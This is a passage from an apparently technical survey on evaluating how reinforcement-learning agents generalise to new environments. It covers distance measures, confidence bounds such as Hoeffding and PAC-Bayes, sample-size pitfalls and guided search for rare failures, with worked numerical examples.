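A stricter approach requires good performance on every task relative to the optimum. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent this way. The agent acts in one environment with no fixed reward and receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state. Goals can form sequences or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

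The agent counts as general, up to depth n and with failure rate δ, if

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π′ P(π′ achieves ψ)

for every goal ψ of depth n or less. If the best possible robot succeeds with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed with probability at least 0.72. An impossible goal does no harm, because the right-hand side is then 0.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a door opens with some probability p when the agent pushes it. Offer the agent a choice between two goals, that the door opens at most r times in a series of pushes or that it opens more than r times. The value of r at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of p. For n > 1, the error in the estimate is at most

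√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201. An agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment.

Few real agents are likely to meet the definition. Richens and colleagues tested agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth and amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so no δ below 1 describes them. The researchers instead used average regret over goals, and could still recover an accurate model of the environment when it was low.

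*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that this problem affects every suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses its action from the current state and goal alone. For any δ below 1, such an agent breaks the bound on some goal, though that goal may be very deep. Depth can have this effect because small shortfalls at each step multiply.

The proof doesn't rule out a bound up to a fixed depth, which is all that Richens and colleagues require. But Lu and colleagues argue that a single weakness that is irrelevant to most goals can still dominate a guarantee over all of them. They propose checking an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. Their procedure compares this knowledge with the transition's true probability, so it is easier to apply in a simulator than in a warehouse.

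The definition also covers only one environment. It requires the robot to achieve different goals in the same building, so the robot may meet it in the warehouse where it trained and fail in the next one. Richens and colleagues make this distinction and argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a warning light and a door lock always switch on together. The robot can plan for every goal in that building without knowing which one controls the other, but it needs to know this in a building where somebody has disconnected the light.

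## How far test environments lie from training environments

If a robot is tested in a warehouse almost identical to the one it trained in, a high score is mostly evidence that it can repeat what it learned. Some standard benchmarks in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying a teacher, have the same problem. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the actions agents take and the states they pass through in training and in evaluation on common benchmarks. The differences are often close to zero. The agents earned almost as much reward as their teachers, so the similarity isn't a result of episodes that ended early.

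### Inside and outside the training range

Researchers usually describe how new a test environment is by comparing its settings with those used in training. Kirk and colleagues give an example with two settings, friction and gravity. In some training environments, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others, gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training environments form two sides of a square.

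Interpolation means testing within the range of conditions covered in training, and extrapolation means testing outside it. In combinatorial interpolation, every value in the test environment occurred in training, but never in the same combination.

| Friction | Gravity | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
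| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

Kirk and colleagues formally define combinatorial interpolation more narrowly, requiring the test point to lie in the convex hull of the training points. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, which here is a triangle where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The point (0.5, 0.5), one of their own examples, lies outside this triangle, so "values seen separately but not together" is the safer definition.

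The agent never sees friction and gravity change at once in training, which makes the test in the second row harder. If the two had varied independently, the training environments would fill the square and the test would be ordinary interpolation.

Kirk and colleagues also rank the types of test by expected difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered scale such as friction is probably the easiest. Unseen combinations that involve an unordered feature, such as a colour scheme, come next, followed by extrapolation along an ordered scale. A new value of an unordered feature is the hardest.

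These categories don't measure distance, since friction values of 1.01 and 10 both count as extrapolation. We can find the distance along one axis by subtracting values, but combining distances along two axes requires a common scale. Suppose we measure gravity in multiples of Earth's gravity. A test with gravity at 0.4 is then 0.1 below the training range, as is a test with friction at 0.4. If we measure gravity in metres per second squared instead, the gravity test is about 0.98 below the range and seems almost ten times as far away as the friction test.

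Researchers often avoid choosing a scale by reporting interpolation and extrapolation separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for example, uses 20 training contexts, 20 test contexts inside the training range and 20 outside it, and gives a score for each set.

### Why seeded levels have no axes

This approach doesn't work when the context is only a random seed, as in Procgen. Seeds 7 and 8 are neighbouring numbers, but their levels may have nothing in common. A new level may be almost identical to a training level or combine obstacles that never appeared together in training, and the seed alone isn't enough to tell which.

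Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely purely on generated levels because researchers can vary only the number of levels the agent trains on. These benchmarks measure generalisation broadly but can't isolate a specific kind. Researchers could label the levels afterwards or take the generator apart to find its hidden settings, but either would take a lot of work. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 21 use seeded generation, though many of these also have features that researchers can control.

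"A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends that future benchmarks combine procedural generation with features that researchers control directly. In Obstacle Tower, a program generates the floor layouts while researchers control the visual features. In MiniHack, researchers can describe an environment in as much detail as they like and let the generator fill in the rest. A warehouse test could similarly fix the width of the aisles and generate the positions of the boxes. Researchers could then average the score over many seeds at each width and see how it changes as the aisles get narrower than those in training.

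### An early test with explicit ranges

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a test of this kind from six simulated control tasks. In CartPole, for example, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Hopper it makes a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task has a default version with fixed settings, a random version that draws each setting from an interval around the default, and an extreme version that draws each setting from just outside that interval. These are the settings for Hopper:

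| Setting | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The researchers trained agents on each version, usually for 15,000 episodes, and tested them on every version for 1,000. Their interpolation score is the success rate when both training and testing use the random version. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

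The table gives average success rates over the six tasks for agents with simple networks that have no memory. A2C and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and EPOpt-PPO is a version of PPO that trains mainly on the lowest-reward episodes.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.14% | 76.63% | 63.72% |
| PPO | 78.22% | 70.57% | 48.37% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.40% | 85.15% | 59.26% |

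Extrapolation was harder than interpolation for all three, but the gap varied a lot between tasks. In CartPole, A2C scored 100% on interpolation and 93.63% on extrapolation. In Hopper, PPO scored 39.68% and 10.36%. Apart from EPOpt-PPO, the methods designed for generalisation did worse than the standard ones, often because they failed to learn even the default version of a task.

The extrapolation score combines tests at different distances from the training environments and omits many kinds of test. If we divide each of Hopper's three settings into low, middle and high ranges, there are 27 combinations. The random version covers the one in which all three settings are in the middle range, and the extreme version covers the eight in which all three are low or high. Neither version covers the other 18, in which only one or two settings are low or high.

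The researchers also chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Because they chose the more distant versions partly for their difficulty, the drop in scores is weaker evidence than it seems that distance causes difficulty.

### Testing every combination of two settings

When only two settings of an environment vary, researchers can test a full grid of their values. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) used a world of 3 × 4 tiles with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. They varied the probability that a move goes in the intended direction and the penalty for each step. The best route depends on both. If the step penalty is high, the agent should take the nearest exit even if it is worth −1, and if moves are unreliable, it should keep well away from the −1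 exit.

The agents trained on four combinations of probability (0.65 or 0.95) and penalty (0.02 or 0.2). The test covered all 620 combinations of 31 probabilities and 20 penalties, and the agents received the true values each time. The new method chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method with the same training.

The grid also shows how far from its training environment an agent starts to fail. One version, trained only at a probability of 0.8, predicted future reward accurately only at probabilities between about 0.78 and 0.82, whatever the penalty. Another, trained only at a penalty of 0.1, predicted it less accurately as the penalty moved away from that value. This second version had the largest prediction errors of any version but still chose the optimal action 91.3% of the time, so how quickly an agent seems to fail with distance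 depends on whether we measure its predictions or its actions.

Only 31 of the 620 tests, those with a penalty of 0.01, are outside the training range, so the average of 93.6% almost entirely measures interpolation.

### States the agent could not have reached

A test can also be new without any change to the rules. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the states of one environment by how an agent could get to them:

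- On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches by following its own policy.
- Off-policy states are those it doesn't reach but another policy could.
- Unreachable states are valid under the rules, but no policy leads to them from the usual starting position.

They use "interpolation" for good performance in off-policy states and "extrapolation" for good performance in unreachable states, so the words have different meanings here than in the friction example. They focus on unreachable states because an agent could do perfectly in all the others by visiting each one in training and storing the best action in a table, which few people would call generalisation.

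The experiments use Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, earning points for covering each one while avoiding five enemies. The game always starts in the same state, so the researchers built a version that let them change the starting state and used it to test agents trained on the usual start.

In one example, filling in a single segment in advance left the player slightly closer to finishing the level but cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten. With one to four segments filled in, or with the player moved to a random position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments.

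The game was still playable with these changes. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%. The comparison is less helpful for the removal of some enemies, because even an agent trained with that change earned only 14%.

An agent whose training was made more varied by taking 50 random actions at the start of each episode earned almost twice as much reward in the tests with unreachable states. But counting changed segments would not have predicted the original agent's failure, because changing one segment out of 88 would count as a very small change.

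### Comparing what an agent can observe

Zhang and colleagues propose a distance that doesn't require a list of settings. It compares the records of interaction that two environments produce. A record of one step is z = (o, a, y), where o is the observation, a is the action and y is the signal the environment returns, such as a reward. The behavioural distance between environments E and E′ is

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup_{π ∈ Π} D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) ).

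Π is a set of probing policies, H is the horizon (the number of steps), and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. For each probing policy, we use D to compare the probabilities of all possible records in the two environments. The distance is the largest of these differences, or their least upper bound ("sup") if Π is infinite and there is no largest one.

Zhang and colleagues don't specify D. One option is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each record's probabilities in the two environments. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no record can occur in both environments.

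Suppose two rooms look the same and each has a door. At each step the agent pushes or pulls, and the signal is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the door opens, it closes again before the next step. Pulling never opens the door. Pushing opens it with probability 0.9 in room A and 0.6 in room B. We use two probes, one that always pulls and one that always pushes.

With a horizon of one step, the pulling probe finds no difference. The pushing probe finds (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|)/2 = 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. With a horizon of two steps, there are four possible records for the pushing probe:

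| Result of two pushes | Room A | Room B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens both times | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Opens only the first time | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Opens only the second time | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Never opens | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.90, so the distance is 0.45. At ten steps it is about 0.76, and it approaches 1 as the horizon grows, because a long enough series of pushes reveals almost any difference in probability. If pulling were the only probe, the distance would be 0 at every horizon. The distance between the same two rooms can therefore be 0 or close to 1, depending on Π and H.

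The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments. If each step can produce 20 combinations of observation and signal, a single probe has up to 20¹⁰ possible records over ten steps, or about 10 trillion. If each probe is a policy that picks one of five actions for each of 100 observations, there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible probes, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Researchers could try a sample of probes, but that gives only a lower bound, since the difference might be larger for an untried probe.

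Camera images add another problem, because two runs in the same warehouse almost never produce identical images. Researchers would have to decide which images count as similar, and the distance would depend on that decision. Zhang and colleagues use the definition to explain what makes an environment new to an agent, but they don't calculate the distance between any real pair of environments. For testing, they recommend environments in which researchers can change one component at a time, such as the available actions.

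### Distance and difficulty

Even an exact distance wouldn't tell us how hard the new environment is. Suppose two rooms are identical except that a visible wall in one is painted red. The first observation is always different, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. An agent that finds its way by colour may fail completely, while one that uses only the shape of the room behaves as before. Rearranging all the walls also gives a distance of 1, but an agent that follows the left-hand wall to the exit may do just as well in the new layout.

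A small behavioural distance d is more informative than a large one. Suppose the return is always between 0 and G, an episode fits within the horizon, and the agent's own policy is one of the probes. The agent's expected return can then differ between the two environments by at most G × d. If G = 1 and d = 0.05, it can fall by at most 0.05. If d = 1, the limit is G, the full range of possible returns, so a large distance is a reason to run a test but doesn't predict the result.

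The distance between two environments' settings can be a poor guide to whether a policy will work in both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* includes environments in which switching a single setting between its two possible values reverses the effect of the agent's actions, so a policy that works for one value usually fails for the other. Nikulski and colleagues cite a 2017 result that agents trained on the Atari game Breakout failed when the paddle was shifted by a few pixels.

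### Distance relative to an agent

Perhaps distance should depend on the agent, since the same red wall is a big change for one agent and irrelevant to another. Witty and colleagues tried this in Amidar by comparing activity in the last layer of the agent's network on test and training states. The agent did worse where the distance was greater, and the filled segments and random starting positions were among the changes that produced the largest distances.

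This method requires access to the network and its training states. Witty and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss failures, because a network might do badly by treating two importantly different states as the same, and the distance between them would then be small.

*Before We Adapt* (2026) provides further evidence that how novel an environment is depends on what the agent observes. The researchers trained world models, which predict what will happen after an action, in one room of a four-room environment and tested them in the other rooms without further training. Predictions became much worse in the new rooms when the models received the agent's global position and direction, but were much more stable when they received its distances from nearby obstacles. The researchers caution that they designed the distance inputs to be less sensitive to a change of room.

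A distance relative to the agent may therefore help explain a failure, but it is a poor basis for comparing agents. If we gave more credit for success in more distant environments, the position-based model would get more credit than the distance-based one for the same success in the same room, only because its inputs there differed more from its training inputs.

### Distance relative to the best policy

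Another option is to relate distance to regret. Nikulski and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of an agent that reuses solutions to old tasks in a new environment. They assume rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The bound increases with the differences in the weights and with any errors in what the agent has learned.

In the simplest case, there is one old task, the rewards haven't changed, and the agent has learned the old task perfectly. The bound then reduces to

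regret ≤ 2κB/(1 − γ)³,

where γ is the discount factor and B is an upper limit on the size of the reward at any step. κ is an upper limit on how much the probabilities of the next state can differ, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states.

The theorem relates this distance to performance, but its bound is very loose. No policy's regret can exceed 2B/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if κ is less than (1 − γ)², which is 0.01 when γ = 0.9. In the 3 × 4 world, changing the probability of moving in the intended direction by 0.005 makes κ at least 0.01, because the probabilities of slipping to either side change too. The probabilities in the test grid are 0.01 apart, so at this discount factor the bound would be uninformative even for neighbouring tests.

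The method also requires the new environment's weights, which the researchers gave the agent in the grid tests. A robot entering an unfamiliar warehouse wouldn't have them. It could estimate them by first trying some actions there, as agents did in a separate experiment by Nikulski and colleagues, but the test would no longer be zero-shot if this took more than one episode.

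## What a finite sample of environments can show

An agent's average score J(π) over a class of environments is easier to bound than its regret in one particular new environment. Standard statistical methods can estimate J(π) with a known error bound if the policy is fixed, every score lies between 0 and 1, and the test environments are drawn independently from the distribution the agent will face. The bound doesn't depend on how the policy works or how many environments the class contains.

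### Estimating an average score

Let X̄ be the policy's average score in n test environments, with one episode in each. We want to know how likely X̄ is to exceed J by t or more. For any λ > 0, this happens exactly when exp(λn(X̄ − J)) is at least exp(λnt). A positive quantity with mean m reaches a level a with probability at most m/a, so

P(X̄ − J ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λn(X̄ − J))].

Because the environments are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one for each environment. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The right-hand side is then at most exp(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument applies to estimates that are too low, so

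P(|X̄ − J| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a 95% interval of X̄ ± √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 200 environments, the interval is ±0.096. If a robot averages 0.80 in 200 warehouses, the interval for J runs from about 0.70 to 0.90. Halving the width takes four times as many environments, and an interval of ±0.01 takes about 18,400.

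Hoeffding's interval is conservative because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation gives at most ±0.069 for 200 environments, but it can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If the robot succeeds in all 200 warehouses, the scores don't vary, so the approximation gives an interval of zero width around a perfect score.

### Ruling out rare failures

A better method for a test without failures starts from the probability of such a result. If an agent fails with probability p in a randomly drawn environment, n independent tests reveal no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when

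p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if no failures occur in n independent tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 7% from the same result.

Even so, showing that a failure rate is very small requires an enormous test. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that considers one accident caused by its self-driving car worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million test miles without such an accident to show this. If it then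 updated the software, it would have to restart the count because the policy would have changed.

### Repeated runs in the same environments

In all these formulas, n is the number of environments, and running an agent many times in each one doesn't increase n. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half the environments of a class and always fails in the other half, so J = 0.5. If researchers drew 10 environments, ran the agent 1,000 times in each, and treated the 10,000 runs as independent, they would report an interval of ±0.014.

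All 1,000 runs in an environment have the same result, so the test is no more informative than ten coin tosses. The sample contains exactly five solvable environments only about 25% of the time. In the other 75% or so of cases, the average is wrong by at least 0.1 and the reported interval does not contain J. The correct n is the number of environments, 10, which gives an interval of ±0.43.

Usually an agent's success also varies within an environment. With m environments and k runs in each, the variance of the average score is

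σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mk),

where σ_B² is the variance of the true success rates between environments and σ_W² is the average variance of the runs within one. More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose the success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which makes σ_B² = 0.09 and σ_W² = 0.16. The standard error is 0.095 with 1,000 runs in each of 10 environments, and 0.035 with a single run in each of 200. The 200 runs are more informative than the 10,000.

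Green and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated flights per drone policy, but on only 40 tracks. A 95% Hoeffding interval for a success rate would therefore be ±0.21, not the ±0.04 that 1,000 independent tracks would give. Environments with different names can also be too alike to count as independent. If 200 warehouses belong to five companies and each company uses one standard layout, the sample may be little more informative than five warehouses.

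### Few training runs

Comparing learning algorithms adds another source of randomness, because the same algorithm produces a different policy each time it trains. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers commonly used only 3 to 10 training runs per task, partly because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor.

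Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a smaller study might have reported. The median scores varied so much that published comparisons could have ranked the wrong algorithm higher. For example, DER may be better than OTR, although OTR's published score was higher. Reliable medians took about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

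Differences in how researchers report scores can matter more than differences between algorithms. Some studies of Atari 100k reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. CURL had seemed better than DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER did far better.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval with every overall score, calculated by a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws runs with replacement, as many as the study has for that game, and then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. The accompanying software library, rliable, does this. The method can't fully make up for a tiny sample, and with three runs per game its intervals are too narrow.

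*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another example, in which the DQN algorithm learns PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. With 10 runs, four of the intervals the paper compares missed the true average, which the researchers estimated from 250 runs. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. The number needed depends on the task and the statistic, so neither 20 nor 100 is a general rule.

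These practices have made comparisons of algorithms more reliable, but they do not measure how well an agent generalises to new games. The stratified bootstrap resamples the training runs and keeps the 26 games fixed. Its interval therefore reflects how much the score could vary if the algorithm were retrained on the same games, and does not estimate the score on a game outside that set.

### Bounds from the training environments

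Hoeffding's interval also assumes that nobody used the test environments to choose the policy. Suppose developers test 50 policies on the same 200 environments and keep the one with the highest score. That score is probably too high, because they have selected for luck as well as skill. They can correct for this by allowing each policy an error probability of 0.05/50, which widens the interval from ±0.096 to ±0.138.

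Training selects from far more than 50 policies, so scores in training environments need a larger correction, which PAC-Bayes bounds provide. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to a pair of probability distributions over policies. The theory comes from supervised learning. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied it to robots by treating each environment as one training example.

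Their bound uses a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ).

- P₀, the prior, is a distribution over policies that researchers fix before they see any of the N environments. It can be a poor guess without making the bound invalid.
- P, the posterior, is the distribution that training produces. The robot draws its policy from P.
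- Ĉ(P) is the average cost of those policies in the training environments, and C(P) is their expected cost in new environments from the same distribution.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far training has moved away from the prior.
- δ is the probability that the sample of environments is so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The square root is the penalty for using the same environments to train and to evaluate. With δ = 0.05, it takes these values:

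| KL divergence | N = 200 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.375 | 0.120 |
| 500 | 1.125 | 0.356 |

If the prior gives k policies equal probability and training selects one, the KL divergence is ln k, so a divergence of 50 corresponds to choosing one of about 5 × 10²¹ policies. For neural networks, researchers often give each weight a normal distribution. If training shifts a weight's mean by one standard deviation without changing the spread, the divergence rises by 0.5, so shifting 1,000 weights this way adds 500. With 200 environments, the penalty then exceeds 1, which makes the bound useless because no cost can exceed 1.

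If new environments are easy to obtain, testing the finished policy on 200 fresh ones is usually better than relying on a PAC-Bayes bound. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound on expected loss that is only 0.087 above the measured average, however the policy was trained. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when environments are scarce, because the same ones can be used for both training and evaluation.

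### Guarantees for robots in new environments

Majumdar and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated ground robot that had to avoid 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The robot's policy came either from a set of 50 candidates or from a continuous range in which ten numbers defined each policy. They calculated each guarantee using a tighter version of the bound with δ = 0.01, and estimated the true success rate from another 100,000 environments.

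| Policies | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 candidates | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 50 candidates | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 50 candidates | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Ten adjustable numbers | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |

These guarantees do cover new environments, and they are fairly tight for the 50 candidates, where the KL divergence can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9. The more flexible policies performed slightly better but had a weaker guarantee.

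For a simulated arm that grasps objects, training on 2,000 objects guaranteed success with at least 70.6% of new ones. The arm used a large neural network, but Majumdar and colleagues took most of it from an existing image classifier and trained only the last three layers. For a small drone, training in 1,000 simulated environments guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights through new obstacle courses. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee closely, because 18 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99%. The guarantee applies to the real drone only if the simulator is accurate.

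### Guarantees for new episodes only

The word "generalisation" in the title of a theoretical paper doesn't always refer to new environments. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove a bound for new episodes in the environment where the agent trained. The return is at least the average over T recorded episodes minus

√( R²τ(1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) · (KL + ln(√2/δ)) ).

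R is the largest reward per step, H is the length of an episode, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting state stops mattering. The mixing time is included because consecutive steps in an episode aren't independent. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each movement of a robot limits what it can observe next, and that collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the correlation.

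Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, KL = 50 and δ = 0.05, with long episodes. The highest possible return is then about 100, and the penalty is about 5 if τ = 10 but about 52 if τ = 1,000. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly rewards become uncorrelated, and warn that underestimating it makes the bound overconfident.

Earlier bounds of this kind were much looser, with a sample requirement that grew as (1 − γ)⁻⁴ instead of (1 − γ)⁻¹. Zitouni and colleagues obtained informative bounds on standard simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. But a guarantee for HalfCheetah covers only further runs with the same body and friction. For zero-shot generalisation, the sample size is the number of environments, not the number of episodes run in each one.

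The same is true of the standard guarantees that Steier (2025) surveys in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. They give the number of episodes after which an algorithm has, with high probability, found a policy within ε of the best one. For an environment with S states, A actions and horizon H, the number grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

### When similar environments are hard to learn from

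For a fixed policy, 200 environments give an interval of ±0.096 even if they have nothing in common. Finding a policy that does well in all of them can be much harder. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* how similar the environments must be for the search to be feasible.

Suppose that a set of environments has the same states and actions, a horizon of H steps and a total reward of at most 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most ξ_r, and the total variation distance between their next-state probabilities is at most ξ_t. The returns of any policy in the two environments then differ by at most H(ξ_r + ξ_t). With H = 100, ξ_r = 0.0001 and ξ_t = 0, the difference is at most 0.01, so it is enough for an agent to learn one environment well. If ξ_r is 0.01 instead, the bound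 is 1, which adds no information because the total reward is already at most 1.

Further assumptions do not always make up for this. Malik and colleagues' Weak Proximity condition adds that a single policy is nearly optimal from the starting state in every environment. They also assume that each environment is easy to solve on its own, and that the learner can sample as many environments as it likes and try any action in any state without travelling there. They prove that even under these assumptions, when ξ_r is around 1/H, there are classes of environments in which finding a policy within 0.25 of the best average return takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon or with the number of features that describe a state and action, whichever is smaller.

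The proof uses a tree with a good path hidden in it. Each state has two actions, which lead to different states at the next level. Halfway down, the tree has 2^(H/2 − 1) branches, or about 560 trillion if H = 100. One of them contains a path to a hidden target, and small rewards along the lower part of this path add up to 1 in every environment. Each of the other branches contains a decoy path that is also worth 1, but its position changes between environments.

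The decoys make any single environment easy, because the learner can enter any branch, search a few levels for the first reward, and follow the rewards to the bottom. But averaged over all the environments, any path that doesn't end at the target is worth at most 2/H (0.02 for H = 100), while the path to the target is worth 1. To find the target, the learner has to search the right branch, and nothing in the other branches indicates which one that is.

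Malik and colleagues prove that learning is tractable under a condition they call Strong Proximity, provided that the results of actions are deterministic and the same in every environment. Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state. The tree doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that has entered a wrong branch needs a different path in each environment.

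Their algorithm builds the policy one step at a time. At each step, it tries every action in n sampled environments, estimates the best return available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. To come within ε of the best average return with probability 1 − δ, apart from errors in the shared policy and in the estimates, it needs

n = (H²/ε²) · ln(2HA/δ).

With H = 20, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 323,000 environments for each step. "Tractable" here means only that the number doesn't grow exponentially.

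The lower bound is a worst-case result, and finding the best route in a real warehouse probably doesn't require ruling out trillions of others. But the bound does show that small differences in rewards aren't enough to make generalisation easy. Malik and colleagues prove a similar result for small differences in what actions do. They describe the setting of their positive result as a toy one, and they expect the exact condition for efficient learning to lie between Weak and Strong Proximity.

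### Searching for failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and after training it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

They therefore trained a second network to predict which starting situations lead to failure. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To search for a failure, they drew many starting situations at random, ran the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

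| | Random testing | Guided search | Typical reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, episodes to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid, episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Each of these is a median over five agents. For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A failure found this way can help researchers fix the agent, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails. One fall in 33 episodes would suggest a failure rate of 3%, which is thousands of times too high. To correct for the search, researchers can weight each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the ordinary probability of situation x and q(x) is the probability that the search selects it.

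Suppose 1% of situations are risky and the agent fails in 2% of those, but never in the others. Its true failure rate is 0.02%. If a search picks risky situations half the time, 10,000 runs will include about 5,000 risky situations and 100 failures, for an uncorrected failure rate of 1%. Correcting for the oversampling gives each risky situation a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected rate is 100 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.02%. Random testing would find only about two failures in the same number of runs, which is too few for a precise estimate.

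With these weights, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. The weights also helped them choose between agents. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 had never fallen by the end, so they could not rank those 36. The weighted search led them to a version more than three times as reliable.

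The correction is unbiased only if the search has some chance of selecting every situation in which the agent can fail. If the predictor gives a dangerous situation a very low risk, the search will rarely select it, and a limited test will usually underestimate the failure rate. This could happen if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search and using the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

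### When deployment differs from the test

All the guarantees above for new environments assume that those environments come from the same distribution as the agent's test or training environments. Even the search for failures covers only situations from that distribution. The assumption no longer holds if a robot moves to another country or a company starts building a different kind of warehouse.

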